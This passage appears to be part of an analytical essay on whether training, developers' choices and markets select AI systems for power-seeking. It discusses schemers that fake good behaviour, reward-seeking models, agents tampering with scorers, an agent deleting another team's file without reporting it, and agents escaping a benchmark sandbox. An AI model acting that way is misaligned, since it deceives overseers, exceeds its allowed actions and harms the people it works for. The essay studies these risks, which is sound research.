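If we treat the model as one member of a population, training is adaptation within that member, like the bakery that starts saving after a bad winter. Training is selection only if we count the model's possible answers, or the tendencies behind them, as the population. The same question of which unit to count came up when new branches of the same chain replaced old shops.

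AI training also differs from market selection in its criterion, because people choose what a grader rewards, whereas a market removes firms that run out of money, whatever anyone thinks of them. A developer can take points off for grabbing resources, much as a dog breeder can refuse to breed from an animal that bites. But breeders don't get exactly what they choose. Soubki and colleagues quote Darwin's warning that a person who keeps selecting for one peculiarity will almost certainly change other parts of the animal by accident.

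Training also differs in its time span and in what carries over. An episode is a single attempt at a task, from the start to the final score. A firm that saves a million dollars this year still has the money next year. In most training, any money or tools the model gathers in one episode are gone by the next, and only the change in its tendencies remains.

Whether training favors gathering resources therefore depends on the length of the episode. In a hypothetical game, an agent earns one point a turn but can instead spend a turn building a tool that adds 0.2 points to every later turn. Over ten turns, building the tool first earns 9 × 1.2 = 10.8 points, against 10 without it. Over five turns, it earns 4 × 1.2 = 4.8, against 5. Training on the five-turn game would discourage building the tool, even though the tool would benefit an agent that could keep it for the next game. The hide-and-seek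 agents that locked away the ramps were like the ten-turn player, because locking them away helped before the game ended.

Training that resets after each episode creates no direct pressure towards the endless accumulation that let Dutta and Radner's hoarding firms survive. It also doesn't directly reward a model for surviving, because a poor score makes the tendency that produced it rarer without eliminating the model. Some of this changes if tasks last for weeks, if a model keeps its files between tasks, or if an episode includes the threat of a shutdown.

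New variants also arise differently in AI training. In Lenski's experiment, a mutation that let bacteria eat citrate had to arise by chance. A neural network uses the same parameters to produce all its answers, so an adjustment that reinforces one answer also changes how the model responds to prompts it wasn't trained on. This can speed up useful learning, but nobody can list in advance everything a reward will select for.

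### Three motives for one score

Mallen and Shlegeris (2025), in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, compare training to selection to predict the motivations of advanced AI systems. They treat a model as a collection of "cognitive patterns", which are computations that influence its actions. For example, one pattern might make a robot pick up any rubbish it sees. A pattern gains influence when it leads to behaviour that training reinforces. Some patterns are motivations, which favour actions that the system expects to lead to a particular result.

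Their main example is a coding agent whose reward depends on passing tests and on a rating from another AI model. They describe three families of motivation that could earn the maximum reward.

A *fitness-seeker* wants reward, or something close to it in the chain of causes by which a pattern gains influence. The best-known type is a reward-seeker. A *schemer* wants something further away, such as a world full of paperclips many years from now. It earns high reward because it expects developers to then deploy it, which would let it gain power for its real purpose. A *kludge* is a patchwork of narrower motives that together earn a high score, such as wanting to pass the visible tests and wanting to please the rating model. Some of its parts may be simple habits with no goal.

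A reward-seeker, a schemer and a kludge can behave identically during training but may behave differently later. Developers can test for the difference by credibly offering a model a high reward for doing something harmful, which some of them call an "honest test". A reward-seeker accepts the offer. A schemer refuses because it expects the developers to remove a model that accepts, and a kludge does whatever its habits produce.

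Reward alone cannot determine which of several equally rewarded families of motives will prevail. Suppose that before reinforcement learning a model acts from a schemer's motives 1% of the time, a reward-seeker's 2% and a kludge's 17%, and that these three earn equal reward. Other motives, which earn less, account for the remaining 80%. Under the replicator equation, the lower-earning motives fade away while the other three keep their relative proportions, so after long training their shares are about 5%, 10% and 85%. A high score is therefore no evidence about which of the three produced it, much as a list of powerful firms is weak evidence about founders.

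The starting proportions therefore matter a great deal, and Mallen and Shlegeris describe several considerations that pull in different directions:

- Almost any long-term goal can lead to scheming, so there are many more possible schemers than reward-seekers.
- A schemer has to work out each time that reward serves its distant goal, which takes extra computation. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* likewise treats reward-seeking as a natural hypothesis because it is a simple goal that needs no unnecessary reasoning of this kind.
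- A kludge's habits are fast and reliable on familiar tasks but do worse on new ones, where a general motive can still find the rewarded action.
- Training rarely runs until behaviour is perfect. Many current models probably finish it without ever trying some kinds of cheating that would have paid.

Their account also distinguishes two kinds of power-seeking. Gathering resources inside a coding task can lead to reward, so training can reinforce it directly, as it did with the ramps. Long-term power comes only after training, as a result of it, so no grader rewards it. A schemer would want such power because it is useful for almost any long-term goal. This is Bostrom's argument, with training added as an obstacle to overcome.

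Mallen clarified in 2026 that the model leaves out a system's own reflection and deliberation, which may turn out to be the main cause of AI motivations. He also expects that once AI systems can remember more and communicate better, they will acquire some of their motives from a culture of their own, as people do. A pattern could spread this way without ever having earned a high reward in training. Mallen and Shlegeris had already warned that their approach would be of little use if each training step depended heavily on chance results of earlier steps.

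### Changing what a model believes about its grader

A model that seeks reward and a model that wants to do what its developers intended will act alike as long as the grader rewards what the developers intended. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) distinguished between the two by changing what models believed about the grader. Bloom and colleagues similarly changed what textile managers knew about their own plants.

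The researchers, from the safety organisation Apollo Research and from OpenAI, made two copies of a model. They trained one on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos, describing a world where the grader preferred one style of computer code and the company's leaders or users preferred another. They trained the other on documents with the preferences reversed. Neither set described how AI models behave, because a model might have imitated the description. The researchers then gave both copies ordinary coding tasks and compared their styles. A model that cares about the grader should write in the style the grader preferred in its documents.

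The two authorities must have opposing preferences. In early trials the documents described only one authority's taste, and models often inferred that everyone else shared it. A model aiming to please users might then copy the grader's style because it expected users to like it too. The team also avoided simply stating the grader's preference in the prompt, because capable models may recognise this as a test. One model reasoned that it should side with the users because graders would reward that.

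To check the method, the researchers trained three models, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership, and the method identified the right authority each time. They then applied it to versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of one reinforcement learning run, which aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. Across 14 coding evaluations, later versions sided more with the grader. The results changed comparatively little where the documents put other authorities in conflict with one another.

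Another test was about honesty instead of coding style. Each model had made a supervisor a promise that it could keep only by leaving its task unfinished.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewards finishing the task | Broke it when the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% |

The belief that the grader rewarded finishing the task roughly doubled the odds of a broken promise in the early version and multiplied them by about 68 in the late version. Højmark and colleagues suspect that the documents also made honesty more prominent, because both sets of documents reduced promise-breaking well below its previous level in the early version. That effect doesn't explain the gap between the two copies of the late version, since both had read about honesty.

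The researchers also applied the method to a version of an open OpenAI model that others had trained to cheat on tests for a higher reward. On average, beliefs about the grader shifted the cheating model's behaviour by 86 percentage points, compared with 33 points for the original model.

These results are strong evidence that some trained models choose their actions based on what they expect a grader to reward. That is goal-directed reasoning in this report's sense, though the goal may be only a high score. Because the tendency grew during training, it also fits the fourth explanation of power-seeking, in which selection produces a capacity to reason. The models' written reasoning supports this too. In evaluations that targeted reward-seeking, two versions of o3 discussed the grader in about three in ten transcripts. But written reasoning can leave things out. In Anthropic's Claude Opus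 4.8, a monitor of the model's internal activity found signs of attention to the grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where the prompt did not mention grading and the model never wrote about it.

The experiment does not show that o3 seeks power. Højmark and colleagues do not try to distinguish a model that wants approval for its own sake from one that wants it to protect some other goal, and only the second would be a schemer. Even a model that wants only approval might eventually try to take control of the grading process to secure its reward. Its behavior when nobody is grading is hard to predict. Mallen and Shlegeris consider fitness-seekers "more controllable" in one sense, because they will probably keep following whatever the people in charge reward.

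Not every model responds this way. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026), a course project, applied the method to Olmo 3, an open model whose developers have published versions from before and after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. The effect did not appear. The project cannot show why, because Olmo 3 and the model studied earlier differ in too many ways, including their training. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that this kind of reinforcement learning always produces reward-seekers.

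### More kinds of task

The variety of tasks in training might explain part of the difference between models. A habit that works on only one kind of task improves only when the model practises that kind, while a general strategy, such as asking what the grader wants, can improve with every task. Suppose a developer divides 1,000 rounds of practice evenly among the kinds of task, and a general strategy benefits equally from every round. The general strategy gets 1,000 rounds however many kinds there are, but each special habit gets 500 rounds with two kinds of task and only ten with 100.

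*Physics of RL*, a post from March 2026, models this idea with equations similar to the replicator equation. In its simulations, reward-seeking that was extremely rare at first could still take over if the tasks were varied enough, and the rarer it was, the more variety it needed. This happened when thinking about reward gave the model an advantage on average and carried over between tasks at least as well as the specialized habits did. The post lists several of its assumptions as probably unrealistic, including that every attempt is either reward-seeking or not, and that getting better at a task in the ordinary way does nothing for a model that also thinks about reward.

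*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. The paper tests the framework on several models and training methods. The framework predicts that more varied training with the same amount of computing favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward.

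If that is right, when developers add new kinds of task so that a model can't rely on narrow tricks, as they often do, they might also make a general interest in the grader more likely. But the prediction applies to every strategy that carries over well, including arithmetic, as a reader of *Physics of RL* pointed out, and perhaps careful checking or a habit of asking permission. *Physics of RL* notes that the same equations could describe power-seeking, which would need to help on enough of the training tasks. Power-seeking would have little advantage on tasks where extra money, access or time rarely improves the score, however varied those tasks were.

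### What a model learns from human writing

Pretraining gives AI systems an indirect link to natural selection. A model learns from text by people whose ancestors competed for food, and it could pick up the writers' urges along with their grammar. LeCun and Zador did not consider this route in their 2019 argument.

Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, thinks that language models absorb human values from statistical patterns in text but lack the drives behind them. Living things have to keep rebuilding themselves to stay alive, so evolution gave them internal signals that stand in for natural selection. A bitter taste, for example, makes an animal spit out a poisonous berry before the berry can kill it. A language model has nothing of its own to maintain and gets its goals from the person who writes the prompt. Heylighen concludes that it has no motive of its own to preserve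 itself, dominate others or compete for resources.

Russell's robot is a problem for this conclusion, because it also gets its goal from somebody else and resists being switched off only because it could not then fetch the coffee. Heylighen replies that no real system could calculate like that robot, because real decisions involve many interacting considerations and the number of possible outcomes grows too fast for any computer to evaluate them all. A buyer who compares products on 24 criteria, with ten possible scores for each, already faces 10²⁴ combinations. An intelligent system needs values to identify what is relevant, and language models learn theirs from people.

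This is a good objection to the idea of an agent that calculates the best of all possible plans. It is weaker against instrumental convergence in general, because an agent doesn't need to compare every outcome to notice that it can't finish a task after someone switches it off. People routinely see that money would help them without ranking every way they might spend it.

Even if Heylighen is right that a model has no drives, the text it learns from can affect how often it acts like someone who has them. In the replicator equation, this effect would be a different starting share. If that text had made the better choice in the earlier example start a thousand times rarer, at 0.01%, the model would make that choice only 1.5% of the time after five time units, instead of 94%. Geodesic therefore focuses its research on the properties a model already has when heavy reinforcement learning begins.

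Human writing is also not a random sample of human conduct. Historians and journalists write much more about Napoleon and Mark Zuckerberg than about the three-quarters of founders who wanted a business they could manage themselves. A model might therefore overestimate how common ambition is, as a reader of business books might. But much of what people write about tyrants is critical, and a model that learned to act as a helpful assistant could learn from the same books to avoid their conduct. Counting examples can't settle which effect is larger, because the model learns from how writers portray ambitious people as well as from how often they appear.

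### The four explanations applied to a trained model

The explanations for why powerful survivors seek power lead to different predictions about AI, and each prediction depends on conditions that developers can partly check or change.

| Explanation of power-seeking among survivors | What it predicts for a trained AI system | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| They reason that power serves their goals | It seeks power wherever it expects power to help, even in situations it never met in training | It plans well and pursues goals that more power would serve; the chance of success is good; nothing else it values, and no safeguard, outweighs the gain |
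| Filtering removed the others | Nothing, unless training or developers' choices do the filtering; then power-seeking behaviour becomes more common without any model reasoning about power | The behaviour already occurs before the filtering starts, and it scores better or goes along with something that does |
| They inherited an urge that once brought power | It gathers resources, control or approval out of habit, and may continue when this no longer helps | Such behaviour paid off within training episodes, or the model learned it from human writing; later situations resemble those that trigger it |
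| Selection gave them the ability to reason | Training makes it better at planning, and it then seeks power for the same reasons as any other planner | Training rewards general planning over narrow habits, and the resulting system has goals that extend beyond the current task |

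## Selection among AI systems by developers, buyers and copying

Selection can act on AI after training as well as during it. Developers decide which finished models to release, customers decide which to pay for, and rival developers copy the ones that sell. If these decisions amount to the kind of selection that shaped animals and firms, the objection from selection no longer applies, and powerful survivors are evidence about AI even if none of them ever reasoned about power.

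### Easy to switch off, or hard

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that AI systems will undergo natural selection because they will meet the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for it: members of a population differ, later versions resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread more than others. He expects that companies will build many AI agents with different goals and abilities, that each new model will resemble older ones because developers reuse designs, data and training tasks even when they train from scratch, and that customers will adopt some models more than others.

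These conditions imply that selection will happen but leave open which traits it will favour. Hendrycks therefore asks what helps an AI system to spread. If a firm has to cut one of two systems, it will probably drop the one that is simple to switch off and keep the one its daily operations depend on. If one company tells its agent never to break the law and a rival tells its agent only to avoid getting caught, the rival's agent has more options, so it will do better whenever it can gain from an undetected offence.

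He calls such traits "selfish", meaning that they help a system spread at the expense of others, whether or not the system intends anything. The lancet liver fluke is selfish in this sense because it makes an ant climb a blade of grass, where a grazing animal will eat them both.

Hendrycks acknowledges in an appendix that a selfish system need not seek power. An agent that hoards resources may spread less than one that uses them to make other agents. He also thinks an AI obsessed with paperclips would do badly among rivals without that obsession. He mentions systems that people might refuse to give up because they charm their users or imitate a dead relative. Selection among AI systems could therefore favour something more like *Pelagibacter*, which became abundant with very few genes, than an empire.

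### Wolves and dogs

In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development can meet Lewontin's conditions for natural selection. They deny that this makes selfish systems likely, because natural selection comes in degrees and AI is far from a typical case. Companies borrow ideas from one another, which tangles lines of descent, and engineers make large, planned changes, whereas evolution mostly works through small, random ones.

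Boudry and Friederich think the most important difference is that people with foresight do the selecting. A wild animal that fights for food may leave more young, but breeders often kill a dog that attacks people, or at least don't breed from it. Both populations meet Lewontin's conditions, but selection favours opposite traits in them. Boudry and Friederich therefore think domestic animals are a better comparison for AI than wild ones.

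Biologists usually count a species as domesticated if humans control its reproduction. AI systems meet that standard because people decide which ones to build and release, whereas house cats are only partly domesticated because most choose their own mates. Domestication doesn't make AI systems safe, since breeders have also produced fighting dogs, and an army could select the deadliest AI.

Hendrycks anticipated this reply, arguing that people under competitive pressure choose whatever keeps them competitive, so their choices have the same effect as natural selection. His example is the move from chess programs whose rules engineers could inspect to neural networks that perform better but that nobody fully understands.

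Boudry and Friederich respond with the example of aviation, which became much safer while airlines competed for passengers. The 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie revealed serious security failures and contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. Passengers and regulators could see what had gone wrong and punish it. The comparison supports their argument only where buyers or regulators can see what an AI system does wrong, and a crash is much easier to notice than a program that quietly alters its own test results.

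They also consider a system that understands how people are selecting it and hides its selfishness. They reply that such a system must already be selfish, so the example can't explain how selection made it selfish. This is a good reply to a theory about selection over many generations, but it does little to rule out a schemer that arises within one training run, a possibility they explicitly leave open.

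### Tame foxes and violent hens

Breeding experiments give some support to both sides. In 1959 the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began breeding silver foxes for tameness alone. His team tested each pup by offering it food while trying to stroke it, and bred from only about one male in twenty and one female in five. The tamest class made up 18% of pups after ten generations and 35% after twenty. Deliberate selection had greatly reduced the foxes' fear and aggression.

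The foxes also became famous for floppy ears and patchy coats, which seemed to be by-products of tameness. In 2019 Kathryn Lord and colleagues traced the founders to fur farms in eastern Canada, where people had been breeding foxes for decades and some of these traits had already appeared. Nobody could tell how much the experiment had changed the foxes without knowing the founders' traits.

A breeder who selects the best individual egg-laying hens can favour violence, because a hen in a shared cage may lay well partly by bullying the others. The geneticist William Muir instead kept or rejected whole cages of related hens according to how the group performed. This reduced the harm that hens did to one another. Between the second and fourth generations, yearly deaths fell from 68% to 8.8%, and eggs per hen rose from 91 to 237.

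Boudry and Friederich quote Darwin's remark that "Man can act only on external and visible characters", and they acknowledge that breeders who didn't understand heredity sometimes got unpleasant surprises, such as poisonous potato varieties. AI developers have a similar problem, because they can test a model's behaviour much more easily than they can read its motives.

### One model withheld, another brought back

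Developers sometimes reject a model for its behaviour. In September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). Reuters (September 2026, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*) cited a Wall Street Journal report that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks. People had expected it to improve greatly on GPT-6 Astra, especially in working without human help (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*).

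OpenAI therefore gave up a more capable product because of how it behaved, as Boudry and Friederich would expect. But the sacrifice was limited, because OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and followed it with GPT-6.2 Astra in November. A company with nothing else to sell might have decided differently.

Customer preferences have sometimes had the opposite effect. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it flattered people too much. The company later explained that it had released the update because users in a small trial seemed to like it, even though some expert testers had felt that something was slightly off.

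In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5. Many users protested, and some compared the change to losing a friend. Within days the company restored GPT-4o for paying customers. In January 2026 OpenAI announced that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o on a given day, and it removed the model from ChatGPT in February.

Hendrycks had predicted that people would protect AI systems they were attached to, and users did this for GPT-4o for six months. They did so because they liked its manner, and the model did not have to plan anything. But the developer still controlled the model and eventually retired it. The episode shows that demand can keep a model in service against its developer's plans, but it does not show that demand favours models that seek power.

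### Cheating among models on sale

Gray Swan, a company that tests the security of AI systems, has measured cheating, a trait that most developers try to remove. For its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, the company gave 20 models ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios and counted how often the agents cheated. Cheating included tampering with the scorer and crossing a boundary that the agent should have respected. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives more of the results.

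| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

In one test, an agent had to free up space in a storage area that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was using and did not report it. The agent would look good to anyone who measured only its own task, just as a hen that lays well by bullying her neighbours looks good if only her own eggs are counted.

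The low cheating rates suggest that developers can greatly reduce cheating. Claude Opus 5.5 also cheated less often than Claude Opus 5, although the estimates are imprecise. Gray Swan's range for Opus 5.5, for example, is 1.2% to 7.8%. The high rates show that a model can reach the market even if it cheats in more than half of its test runs.

It is harder to find out whether developers lose customers when their models cheat. Gray Swan measures how often models cheat, not how many people use them, and we would need both figures over time. Cheating could become more common even if no customer wanted it. Suppose two models each do half of all the work people give to AI, and one cheats on 5% of its tasks and the other on 50%. The second is cheaper, so its use grows by 50% in a year while use of the first grows by 10%. The share of AI tasks that involve cheating then rises from 27.5% to 31%, though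 neither model has changed.

Customers can push back only against behavior they notice. The project *Reward Hacking in the Wild* lists 3,607 public complaints about AI agents on its page *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*. Nobody has verified the complaints, and an AI classifier sorted them into overlapping categories. About 43% were about agents that did more than the user wanted and 17% were about destructive actions, but only 1.2% were about tampering with tests.

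This doesn't show that tampering is rare. A programmer soon notices a missing folder, but may never notice that an agent rewrote a test so that faulty code would pass. Complaints leave out successful deceptions, much as Wald's sample of returning bombers left out those that were shot down.

Asking the model is not a reliable check either. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* describes cybersecurity tests by the British government's AI Security Institute, in which all five leading models took banned shortcuts. When testers asked the models about this, they said it was wrong less than half the time. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* explains that it used another AI model to look for cheating in the records of each run, and that it treats its figures as lower bounds because this monitor may have missed some cases.

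### Copying without breeding

AI agents can also pick up behaviour from one another while they work. Boudry and Friederich think that copying between lineages makes AI development less like natural selection, but such copying can still spread behaviour that nobody wants. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents, based on six leading models, that could see a shared record of their teammates' work.

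When Vaid told agents that any work passing the visible tests would count, 33% cheated in the first round, before there was anything to copy. After seeing a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated. Most agents copied a cheat even when it was labelled as having failed review. Agents who had earlier seen an accepted cheat also cheated more often on a new problem with an empty record (70%, compared with 32% of those who had seen no earlier work). In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

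In terms of Price's equation, this is change within members. When a developer rejects work that involved cheating, other agents that took the idea from it still have it. They probably lose the habit once their shared records are gone, because seeing a cheat does not change a model's parameters. The habit could last longer if agents save notes between tasks or if developers train new models on records of old ones.

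Boudry and Friederich concede to Hendrycks that selection could favour AI systems that resist being switched off if AI systems began copying themselves without human supervision, competed for computing time and money, and had some source of variation. They describe AI systems that copy themselves and compete in this way as having "gone feral", like domestic animals that escape and breed in the wild. They think such systems might plan their own development instead of leaving it to blind selection, but agree that their escape could be a grave danger.

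Faisal reports that in July 2026 OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity benchmark escaped their isolated environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board as they looked for ways to fool the benchmark's scorer. They had escaped human control for a time and were learning from one another, but Faisal does not report that they copied themselves, so by Boudry and Friederich's definition they were closer to escaped dogs than to a feral population.

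OpenAI could retire GPT-4o because it ran on computers under OpenAI's control. But when a developer publishes a model's parameters, anyone can download, modify and share the model, and the developer can't withdraw those copies. Gray Swan tested four such open models, and they cheated in 16.6% to 44.1% of runs. People still choose which open models to copy, but no single person or company controls that selection.

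### The models that stay in the laboratory

Gray Swan's list contains only models that their developers chose to release. Developers try to remove models that seek power, so survivorship bias is likely to make power-seeking look rarer than it is. A list of powerful firms makes it look more common, because markets may keep firms that seek power.

The kind of misbehaviour also affects which models pass safety tests. Suppose developers train 1,000 models, of which 100 cheat openly, 100 cheat only when they expect nobody to notice, and 800 never cheat. Safety tests stop 90% of the open cheaters, 10% of the hidden ones and none of the rest.

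| | Trained | Released |
|---|---|---|
| Cheat openly | 100 | 10 |
| Cheat only when unobserved | 100 | 90 |
| Never cheat | 800 | 800 |
| Total | 1,000 | 900 |

Suppose developers train 1,000 models and release 900 of them. Cheaters make up 20% of the trained models but only 11% of the released ones. Half of the cheaters in the trained group are hidden, compared with nine in ten in the released group. A customer choosing a model needs to know about the 900 released models, but someone studying whether training tends to produce models that cheat or seek power needs to know about all 1,000.

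The low score of GPT-6.2 Astra is good news about that model but weak evidence of how OpenAI's training usually turns out. GPT-6.1 Astra came from the same company less than two months earlier and failed its tests. If a developer keeps adjusting a model until it passes a particular test, passing is also weaker evidence of how the model will behave elsewhere. Gray Swan reduces this problem by keeping its test questions private, and so out of training data.

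Developers could correct much of the bias by publishing a count of every model they submitted for safety testing before release, with the results for each and the reason any were withheld. Even the count alone would help, as the number of missing planes did in Wald's equation. The public heard about GPT-6.1 Astra because journalists reported on it and OpenAI confirmed the story, so there may be other withheld models known only to their developers.

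For a withheld model, it would also help to know what the developer did next. OpenAI may have retrained GPT-6.1 Astra until it behaved better, which would be adaptation within one member of the population, or dropped it for a different candidate, which would be filtering. The difference matters for the next model because filtering works only if some candidates already behave well.

Like Lenski's frozen bacteria, versions of a model saved during training would show when a behaviour first appears. Testers could run the same tests on each version, before and after safety training, to see whether the safety training removed cheating or only made it harder to detect.

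A few such records exist, including the published versions of Olmo 3 and the stages of o3 that Apollo Research and OpenAI compared. Both cover particular models, so neither shows how many other models their developers trained but did not release.
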